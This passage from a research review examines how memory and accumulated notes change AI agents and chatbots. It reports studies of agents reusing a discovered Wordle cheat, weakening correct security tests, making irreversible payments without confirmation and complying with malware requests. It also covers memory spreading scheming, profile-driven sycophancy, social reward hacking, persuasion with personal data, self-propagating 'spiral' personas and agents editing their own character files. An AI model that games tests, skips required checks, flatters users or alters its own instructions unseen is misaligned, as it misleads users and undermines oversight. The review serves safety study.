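The researchers also ran a simulation in which the agent's record built up over 100 customer requests. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe until around the sixtieth request, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This supports the idea that one lucky success can establish a bad habit, but ten questions give only a rough measure of safety. The simulated customers could also be unusual. One published rating prompt, for a sales conversation about a drone, instructs the model to give a high score only if the seller lies.

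An agent can also keep using a bad shortcut that it discovered itself. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle, a word puzzle, with a memory that carried over between games. The solution was hidden where they could find it. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover this cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setup.

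### Harm from notes on harmless work

In those cases, the agent was rewarded for the bad action itself. Notes can also make an agent less safe when all its past work was harmless. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarize its strategies. Its success rate on a set of 50 such problems rose from 46% to 60%. They then put these strategies in its context and gave it 160 requests to write malicious software. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, presumably because its code was irrelevant or incomplete.

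Some of this change may come from other differences in the prompt rather than from the strategies. Before the coding work, the prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterward, it also included an instruction to use memories of successful tasks to help complete the current one. That instruction alone might make refusals less likely, and the prompt was also much longer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models with ReasoningBank and with an older method that stores workflows from past tasks. All the stored experience came from harmless tasks. For five of the models, they also tested the effect of length by replacing the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser requests that four of these models carried out when they used ReasoningBank.

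| Model | No notes | Notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |

Length therefore explains little of the increase. The effect is smaller than the one Shao and colleagues found, but it appeared in every model and also in simulated household tasks. Retrieving more notes at once made the effect worse, and it did not fade in runs of more than 800 steps. A later risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), builds on Shao and colleagues' work and compares models with and without memories of highly rated past actions.

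Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the notes' focus on action. The notes describe how to finish tasks but hardly ever when to refuse them. But an added failure does not always mean that a model has become less cautious. In 38.9% of the household cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed from safe to unsafe, the notes had mainly helped it format its output correctly. Formatting errors had apparently kept it from completing these harmful tasks before.

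Selecting the most effective notes can increase harm. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), five agents revised written procedures, called skills, and kept the versions that worked best on harmless tasks. Harmful requests played no part in either step, but the agents carried out more unsafe actions when they later received such requests. A procedure that makes an agent more effective may also help it with harmful tasks.

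### Notes that are broader than the lesson

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in current models without any harmful requests. In one experiment, the agent maintained a small piece of code. The code was correct and locked, but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such sessions, the agent's notes often contained a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test."

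The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with 348 software tasks. The tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by violating it. The prompt warned against cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of the tasks without notes and 74% with them, while the rate for Claude Fable 5 barely changed. In another set of tasks, the tests were right and the locked code was faulty. Agents with notes weakened tests that had correctly caught security flaws, including a flaw that gave administrator rights to an unknown type of user.

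The notes came from one kind of repair, and the software loaded them automatically. The effect would probably be weaker if the notes were more varied or if the software retrieved only relevant ones. Still, this is the strongest evidence that an agent's notes can change its behavior on ordinary work, because the models were recent and wrote the notes themselves.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a lesson can become too broad. The agent can leave out a condition when it writes the note, or it can apply a properly limited note to the wrong situation. Suppose acting without asking is appropriate for file cleanups and harmful for all other tasks. An agent that exactly follows the note "for file cleanups, act without asking" does no harm. If the note says only "act without asking," the rate of harmful actions equals the probability that a task is not a file cleanup. If 95 of the next 100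 tasks are file cleanups and five are payments, the agent will make five unchecked payments. Its overall success rate might hardly change, so judging the note by task success would give little reason to reject it.

In another experiment, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. A judging model rated 93% of the agents' 599 notes about this as broader than the instruction. In later simulated tasks with high stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took irreversible actions without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, up from less than 1% without notes. When Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, the rates were usually lower but still ranged from 10% to 60%, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

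### Whether memory changes an agent's goals

Before most of these experiments, Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that memory can change a system's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend. Herd reasons that companies have a strong incentive to give agents memory, because a worker who could never learn anything new would be hard to employ. An agent with memory will accumulate beliefs as well as skills, and some beliefs change how it applies its goals.

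Herd compares this to a child who may always have cared about animals, but becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing them. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and honest to people might store the conclusion that some AI systems count as people. Its stated values would stay the same, but it would apply them to those systems too. Herd thinks developers can't easily filter out such beliefs, because an agent acquires them through the same kind of learning that makes it useful.

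Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that long-term memory could turn occasional scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, into consistent behavior. During one such episode, the model might write its reasons for scheming into memory, where later sessions could read them and scheme too.

When Herd made this argument in April 2025, he knew of no agent with the kind of memory he had in mind, and he described his examples of chatbots that changed their stated values as anecdotes. He also thinks reflection could make an agent's values more coherent in a good direction as easily as in a bad one. He proposed testing the idea in simple text environments.

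Later experiments support part of this argument. Agents with notes act differently in ways that matter for safety, but most of the results have a simpler explanation than a change of goals. An agent that updates a correct test may just be applying a procedure too broadly. If better formatting helps an agent carry out a harmful request, that isn't evidence about its goals either.

The best evidence for a shift in working goals comes from a variation by Liang and colleagues in which the user told the agent to "prioritize speed here" during one chore. Agents usually recorded this one-time preference as a general priority. Only 32 of the 575 notes they wrote afterward limited it to the task at hand, and a judge classified at least 77% of each model's notes as lasting goals. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped optional safety checks in 72% of high-stakes coding cases, more often than with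 notes about not asking for confirmation.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a stronger effect. Initially aligned models moved toward unaligned behavior when deviations repeatedly earned high rewards, but those rewards directly favored breaking the rules. There is still no comparable evidence for Herd's more striking scenario, in which an agent reaches a new moral conclusion by reflection and then acts on it for months.

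### Reading and deleting the notes

One reply to Herd is that notes, unlike weights, are easy to read, correct and delete. ReasoningBank stores each note with the record of the attempt it came from, so a reviewer can check whether the record supports the note.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that deleting all the accumulated memory made unsafe answers much less common, but the useful lessons are lost too. GPT-4o, for example, would have to write its program for the Game of 24 again.

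Developers would therefore rather remove only the harmful notes, but these can be hard to identify. In the main tests by Zhao and colleagues, every note came from a harmless task, so a filter for dangerous content would have found little to remove. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how broad each note was, but the ratings did not consistently predict which notes led to unsafe actions. The number of notes also makes the harmful ones harder to find. After 684 tasks, ReasoningBank could hold more than 2,000 notes.

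Developers can also change how the agent uses its notes. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat them as references and decide independently. Refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovers a little over a quarter of the loss. In the cases with misleading ratings, the average rate of bad decisions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction did not reduce success on the software problems, so it is worth including, but it is not enough. Zhao and colleagues added notes about refusing harmful requests, which reduced unsafe behavior but also led agents to refuse harmless tasks.

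Developers also need to test the agent with its notes in place, because reading a note does not reliably show what the agent will do with it. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change to the agent, running safety tests before the change takes effect and keeping earlier versions to return to. These measures take advantage of how easy notes are to remove, but they work best before the agent acts. In one of the simulations by Liang and colleagues, an agent that had learned not to ask for confirmation sent $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account, and deleting its note afterward would not recover the money.

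## User profiles, agreement and drifting opinions

A consumer chatbot's notes are mostly about a person, while an agent's are mostly about tasks. Suppose Ana misses her sister's birthday dinner because she would rather stay home, and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. If the chatbot's notes record that she has had an exhausting year, its reply may become gentler, or it may stop mentioning that she let her sister down. A gentler tone adapts the reply to Ana, but leaving out criticism she deserved is sycophancy. Much of the research on personalization depends on distinguishing these two changes.

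### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with histories from real users. The researchers recruited 38 students at American colleges, who agreed to send a study chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini any text question they would normally ask a language model. Over about two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from statistics to food and stress. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged about 34,000 tokens.

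The researchers then took ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the conflicts so that any of the students could plausibly have asked about them, then gave them to five models. Each model answered with no added context, with unrelated conversations, with a student's transcript, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that transcript.

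GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic only if it contained no hint that the user had done something wrong. These labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change in percentage points with each type of user context.

| Model | No context | Change with transcript | Change with profile |
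|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |

With a profile, Gemini excused the user in about three quarters of its replies, up from less than a third without one. The result for Llama is the least reliable because the model wrote gibberish for 38% of the transcripts, which the researchers had to exclude.

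Some of the increase did not come from knowing the user, since unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A model that guessed a student's personality accurately was also no more likely to excuse the student than a model that guessed badly.

Unlike the transcript condition, the profile condition included both a user profile and an instruction to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction had more influence than the profile. A commercial chatbot would probably have both, so their combined effect is the relevant one for estimating risk. But a developer who wanted to reduce that effect would need to know which of them to change.

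### Agreeing with users and mirroring their views

A model can also adopt a user's viewpoint without praising or excusing anyone. Jain and colleagues call this "perspective sycophancy" and use "agreement sycophancy" for excessive agreement or flattery. To measure perspective sycophancy, they asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. For each topic, students saw two explanations, one written with their own transcript in the context and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how close each was to their political views.

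Adding the transcript made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer the student's politics from it very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. A long context of any kind may therefore make a model more agreeable, but mirroring requires information about the person.

It is also harder to say when mirroring is a fault. If a chatbot explains a tax cut to a conservative and a tax credit for poor families to a liberal, both explanations may be accurate. The harm would come from each user getting a narrower view of politics over many conversations, which a rating of one explanation cannot measure.

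Personalization can affect some kinds of agreement without affecting others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on moral conflicts from the same kind of forum. With personalization, seven used more emotionally validating language, but the way the models assigned blame did not change systematically. On open-ended requests for advice, personalization made the models less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

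This conflicts with the large increases Jain and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the personalized replies in the nine-model study also hedged more. A reply hedged so heavily that the criticism disappears would count as sycophantic under Jain and colleagues' rule, even without a statement that the user was right. The studies also tested different sets of models, and Jain and colleagues' results varied a lot between models.

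### How a write rule can remove the correction

For questions with a correct answer, a summary of the user can be worse than the full history. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used invented conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then tested whether a model later answered correctly. Across three memory systems and five models, sycophancy was higher than when the model was given the earlier chats themselves. The step that extracts notes from the conversation was a substantial cause.

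One plausible explanation is that extraction separates a belief from the objections to it. Suppose Ana writes that antibiotics cure colds. The chatbot explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't work against viruses, but she isn't convinced. The transcript contains the whole exchange, but a write rule for listing lasting facts about Ana might save only "Believes antibiotics help with colds." When she later asks about her son's cold, the model receives her belief without the correction.

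Other notes can also cause trouble. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs objective questions with memories that contain strong, false opinions, and the questions never ask for an answer from the user's point of view. The memories record a firm belief, a preference tied to the user's identity, or a claim of expertise. If a note says the user is a nutritionist, for instance, a model may defer to the user's mistaken ideas about diet. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds an error that can occur only in a system that claims to remember. The user refers to something not in the store, such as a plan the chatbot supposedly approved last week, and the model confirms it.

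In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update included changes meant to help the model use memory, and OpenAI thought these might have contributed to the flattery in combination with new training rewards. But OpenAI fixed the problem by adjusting the model's instructions and then restoring the earlier version, and it described no change to what ChatGPT had stored about its users. The episode therefore provides little evidence about memory, and none that memory alone makes a chatbot flatter people.

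### Agreement that the facts do not support

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a profile causes unwarranted agreement. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each inviting the model to agree with a claim. They labeled each claim as false, contested or impossible for anyone but the user to verify. An automated grader flags a reply only if the model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. The grader matched human judgments in about 92% of cases.

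Fourteen models answered the same messages with different contexts. The table shows the average change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with no added context.

| Context before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.4 |
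| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Another user's profile | little change |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics, no profile | −1.5 |

The fifth row helps answer the question that Jain and colleagues left open. Another user's profile had almost no effect, even though it looks much the same and occupies the same place in the context, so the increase must depend on the match between the profile and the person asking. The effect was also much weaker when 32,000 tokens separated the profile from the message, so it would probably be stronger in a product that inserts the profile next to each new question.

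All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The small increase for Claude Opus 4.6 and the earlier study's result for GPT-5.1 show that a model can receive a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

The average of 7 points is far below the increases that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini and Claude, partly because it includes models that almost never agreed inappropriately to begin with. Profiles also had less effect than the user's attitude in the message. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those who seemed open to it.

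### Opinions that change as the context grows

Context can also change the opinions a model expresses even when there is no user to agree with. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, had them debate or read, and then asked the same questions again.

The researchers use "belief" for two things they can observe. A stated belief is the model's answer to a question about its position, such as a choice between a supporting and an opposing statement. The other is behavior, a choice of action that implies a position. For example, a model might state a belief by speaking in favor of veganism, or imply it by picking a vegan restaurant when it has to book a table. Neither measure establishes what the model represents internally, a question the researchers leave aside.

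In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas or requests that might be unsafe. In a variant, one model tried to persuade the other, for example with facts or an appeal to empathy. In the reading test, the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

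| Model | Statements after debate | Actions after debate | Statements after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its statements when another model gave it facts to persuade it. The models changed less when they researched a topic on the web themselves, probably because the research software collects short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

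These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot's answers would change in ordinary use. The researchers chose the safety requests because one model accepted them and another refused, which left unusual room for movement. Some answers may also have changed only because a model can answer the same question differently the second time. The direction of the changes is more convincing than their size, because the models' stated opinions consistently moved toward the politics of the text they had read. The opinions moved further after conservative texts, most likely because the models' initial answers were mostly progressive.

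After debates, Claude's actions changed much more often than its stated opinions. When the researchers varied the length of the persuasion, the stated opinions of GPT-5 and Claude changed in the early rounds and then leveled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking such a model only for its opinion might therefore miss later changes in how it acts.

Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text caused the change. They blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question, up to 200 at a time, but this did not consistently reduce the effect. Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases when the 200 closest sentences were removed from conservative texts. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than particular facts. Their measure of closeness could have missed relevant passages, but if they are right, a user could not undo a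 shift by deleting the notes that mention the topic.

The researchers measured each shift immediately, so nobody knows how long it would last. For a shift to outlast a conversation, the system would have to store the text that caused it or a conclusion drawn from that text. Short notes about a user's job and diet would omit most of this material, but a search through past chats could retrieve it. A user who mostly shares articles from one political side could then receive replies that lean the same way. This would be drift, because the user's reading habits would set the direction, unless something also favored replies that the user liked.

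### How the user can change too

So far, this report has treated the user as a fixed source of text. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails in a long relationship. They introduce the term "social reward hacking" for when an AI system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being.

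Two examples are flattery and using emotion to keep a relationship going, as when chatbots from the companion app Replika tried to talk users out of deleting the app. This can happen without anyone intending it.

This differs from other reward hacking because the person who supplies the score also changes. A user's preferences define what the system should achieve, and the user's perceptions determine its rating, so a chatbot that influences both can affect the target as well as the measurement. This creates a conflict between the user's present and future interests. For example, a student may want finished homework tonight but also want to be able to do the work alone by the exam.

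A simple calculation separates a chatbot that adapts to its user from a user who adapts to the chatbot. Let r(y, u) be the chance that a user with tastes u approves of replies in style y. Over several months, the style changes from y to y′ and the user's tastes change from u to u′. The rise in approval is

r(y′, u′) − r(y, u) = [r(y′, u) − r(y, u)] + [r(y′, u′) − r(y′, u)].

The first bracket measures how much better the new replies suit the user's original tastes, and the second measures how much the user's tastes have moved toward the new replies. Suppose Ana approves of 60% of replies in January and 80% in June. If in January she would have approved of 70% of the June replies, each bracket equals 10 percentage points.

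Researchers cannot go back to January and ask Ana what she thinks of the June replies, but they could estimate her answer by showing those replies to similar people who have not used the chatbot. They would also need a comparison group, since people's tastes change for other reasons. A change of taste can be good for someone, as when a user learns to value honest criticism, so a large second bracket alone would not establish social reward hacking.

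### Whether approval favors unwarranted agreement

Selecting replies by user approval favors flattery only if users reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three datasets of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference was for agreement with true claims.

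This weakens the view that people reward flattery whatever the subject. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward based on votes like those in Chatbot Arena could therefore push a model toward unwarranted agreement on the subjects where people ask for personal advice. The contrast also suggests that developers can remove that pressure by changing how they recruit and instruct raters.

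### Whether personal data makes a model more persuasive

If a profile made a chatbot much more persuasive, memory would also increase its power to change the user. Two well-known experiments from 2025 appear to give conflicting results on whether a profile has this effect.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, describes the first experiment. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. The experimenters assigned the topic and the side. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

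The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reports that people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) This means that in debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 would beat a human 64.4% of the time. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, too small a difference to rule out chance.

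The 81.2% figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal data. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812/1.219) gives about 1.49, so the data alone raised the odds by an estimated 49%. The paper originally called this difference statistically significant, but the researchers withdrew that claim in Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, after finding a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%, so the experiment can't establish that personal data helped.

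In the other, far larger experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: putting a participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, training the model on personalized conversations, and using a second model to pick replies based on the participant's details. On average, personal data moved opinions by an additional 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. For comparison, a model with only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points.

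The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they make different comparisons. The headline result from Salvi and colleagues compares a model that has personal data with people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compare models with and without the data. The studies also use different units, and a change in odds on a five-point scale does not convert directly into points out of 100. When the comparison is the same, the smaller study's interval is wide enough to include both a tiny benefit and a large one. The larger study gives the better estimate for a single conversation.

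Other evidence is mixed. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which customized messages worked no better than one generic argument. In an earlier study by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched people's psychological profiles. That study included advertising and health messages as well as political ones, so personal data may help more when someone is choosing a product than when defending a political opinion.

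Hackenburg and colleagues increased persuasion more with methods other than personalization. Asking the model to pack its argument with information added 2.29 points to the effect of the basic instruction. They also had a second model choose, at each turn, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change the user's opinion most. This added 2.32 points for open models, about five times as much as personalization did, but only 0.63 for commercial ones. Where such methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

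These experiments test influence within a short exchange, with little personal information. A chatbot with years of history would know more about the user, and Kirk and colleagues argue that people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. Such short experiments could miss influence that depends on trust. Still, even a single conversation can have lasting effects. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

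### What users gain from being known

Personalization can be worthwhile without influencing the user. Ana's allergy is a fact, and a reply that accounts for it is better than one that ignores it. Much of what people want from memory is to stop repeating their circumstances and to get suggestions they can use.

In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), people used a chatbot for managing stress, and one group's chatbot also remembered measurements from a wearable device. In that group, 40.7% praised the memory or its use of their data, compared with 14.3% in the control group. Fewer people in the wearable group doubted that the chatbot understood them, and members of the control group asked for the kind of memory they lacked. The chatbot with wearable data also put more emphasis on techniques for calming the body, so the data changed the content of the help as well as its tone.

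*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of a companion agent for 14 days. Their messages became shorter, while their average rating of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. The agent may have needed less explanation because it remembered more, or users may have learned how to talk to it.

Measuring user satisfaction cannot distinguish these benefits from flattery, because people may enjoy both, so a study needs a standard that does not depend on the user's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use labels for each claim, and *Recalling Too Well* uses questions with known answers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent ignores, limits or updates a memory when it should, and also whether it uses one when it should. A model could avoid all memory-induced sycophancy by ignoring its memory, but it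 would then also ignore facts it needs, such as the reason not to offer Ana peanut butter cookies.

The best way to judge personal advice is often by a later outcome, such as whether Ana and her sister are on good terms six months afterward. Such outcomes are slow and expensive to measure, which is one reason researchers use the opinions of Reddit users instead.

### Whether anyone has observed the full loop

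The closest thing to a test over time is a randomized trial at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions for one group, a description of the person based on a long survey for another, and no personal information for the third.

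People in the first two groups noticed the personalization, but they felt no closer to the chatbot than the third group did, found it no more competent, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions. Closeness and perceived competence rose in all three groups, so daily use had more effect than memory. Akbulut and colleagues summarize an earlier trial in which memory also did not affect a chatbot's appeal or users' emotional well-being, although it made users more likely to see the chatbot as a friend.

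The amount of personal information in people's messages grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. What a user reveals goes into later summaries, so memory could encourage disclosures that then add to it. The evidence is weak, because the analysis was exploratory and the difference in average disclosure between the memory group and the third group was not significant after correction. People in the memory group also did not report that their conversations had become more intimate than those in the other groups.

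The trial had enough participants to detect moderate effects but might have missed small ones, and five days is short compared with years of use. Before the trial began, the researchers also changed the chatbot's instructions because it sometimes heightened the emotional tone of conversations. A product without that change might have had stronger effects.

None of these studies has observed the full loop. Jain and colleagues collected real histories but generated the sycophantic replies afterward, so the students never reacted to them in a continuing conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fixed contexts, and Geng and colleagues studied models without users. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a lasting change in people, but no chatbot took that change into account in later conversations. In the DeepMind trial, replies could influence users and memory fed users' words back to the chatbot,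 but the researchers did not measure whether the chatbot became more sycophantic or whether its summaries favored what people had liked.

A study of the loop would have to randomly assign people to chatbots with and without memory for several months and save the replies and notes. Independent judges could then check whether the advice became worse as approval rose. The researchers could also give one user's later notes to a fresh copy of the original model to see whether the notes alone reproduce the change. They could show the later replies to new users to see whether the original user's tastes had shifted. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT in A/B tests, so it could run much of this study with its existing methods, but it would have to follow users for longer and measure more than what they like.

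## Personas and instructions that outlast a conversation

A note in Ana's memory store changes only her own chatbot. If she posts it publicly, strangers can copy it into their own chatbots, and it then shapes the replies they get. Users are especially likely to share and copy text that gives a chatbot its character, because some grow attached to a particular voice and want it back in the next chat.

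### Mystical personas on Reddit

In spring 2025, some people announced on Reddit that they had "awakened" their chatbots. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), these chatbots, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, took on characters that talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. The users began posting manifestos that the chatbots had written, and often started forums for them or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas and considers most of them parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs.

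Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, by hand. The post gives screenshots and a typical sequence of events, but no count of cases and no comparison group. A search like this finds only people who post, so it would miss someone whose chatbot turned mystical for an evening and who then lost interest. The reports are therefore good evidence that the pattern exists, but very weak evidence of how common it is. Lopez also says that the effects on users ranged from very good to very bad.

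Users carried the personas from chat to chat by copying text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this type in any chatbot. A "spore" is a fuller record of one particular persona, which lets a user restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half the attempts produced a persona of this type.

A commenter on the post described making such a text during what they called an episode of "ChatGPT psychosis". They had been feeding whole transcripts from one model to another, then asked the chatbot to condense its character into something shorter. Pasting the short version into a new chat seemed to bring back the same character on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but models that reason before answering tended to drop it. The commenter was doing by hand what a memory system does automatically, with the summary acting as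 a write rule and the pasting as retrieval.

### Whether ChatGPT's memory was responsible

Some users credited ChatGPT's ability to draw on past chats, which launched on April 10, 2025, with helping their persona emerge. But Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a trickle after that, and a surge at the start of April, before the feature launched. Lopez therefore suspects a March 27 update to GPT-4o, but does blame the memory feature, in a footnote, for the overlap between persona cases and psychosis. The case dates come from what users posted later and could be off by a week or more, so the timing casts doubt on the memory explanation but doesn't rule it out.

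Memory could also have sustained personas that it did not start. Before April 10, a user who opened a new chat usually had to paste something in to get the character back. After that, the software might supply enough of the old conversations to bring the character back without the user pasting anything.

The decline of the personas suggests that they depended on the model checkpoint. Posts became less frequent in August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which Lopez thinks was the likely cause. Many users grieved for the model and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days.

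### Sceptical readings of the reports

One commenter objected that the users' beliefs explain their behavior. People who think a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf, and the commenter saw this as misguided altruism that can be explained without a parasite. The commenter compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a strange text that infects its hosts, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a relationship can be harmful even if the user has good motives, and that the personas also fed people's sense of their own importance.

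Another reader liked the comparison with religion, because a text that prompts copying will spread whether or not its claims are true. The first commenter agreed that truth matters little here but asked why this text spread when thousands of other chatbot outputs did not. Answering that requires an account of people's beliefs and feelings, and without one the parasite label predicts very little. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, tries to remedy this by deriving predictions from parasitology, while admitting that the analogy is imperfect.

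A different objection is that a seed might only trigger a character that the model was already prone to adopt. In prion diseases, similarly, a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold, but they already had the potential to do so. Lopez reports that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests that the same ideas arose many times independently. Another commenter had seen closely related themes in language models' output in 2023. If seeds only trigger existing tendencies, removing them from the internet would achieve little, because an ordinary mystical conversation could bring out the same persona. An experimenter could check by rewriting a seed's content and seeing whether the resulting character changed with it.

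### Agents that edit their own character files

In the persona cases, people had to do the copying, but OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents, has persistence built in. It keeps the agent's character and memory in ordinary text files, and it connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files and scheduled tasks.

In OpenClaw, a file called SOUL.md describes the agent's character. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using it for things like tone, opinions, humor and bluntness, and advises against writing a life story. Other files hold operating instructions, facts about the user and long-term memories. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software inserts the main files into the model's context on every turn, cutting each one off at 20,000 characters by default. OpenClaw loads the long-term memory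 file only in private sessions, to keep personal notes out of group chats. When a conversation is about to outgrow the context, the software prompts the agent to save anything important before compressing the older text.

The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. If a user complains that the agent is too polite, it can add "be blunt" to SOUL.md, and from the next turn on it is blunter with everyone it talks to. The *OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide*, written by a third party, says that an agent must notify its user whenever it changes this file. If that rule is only a line in the agent's instructions, it holds only as long as the agent follows it and leaves it in place. Outsiders can also tamper with such files.

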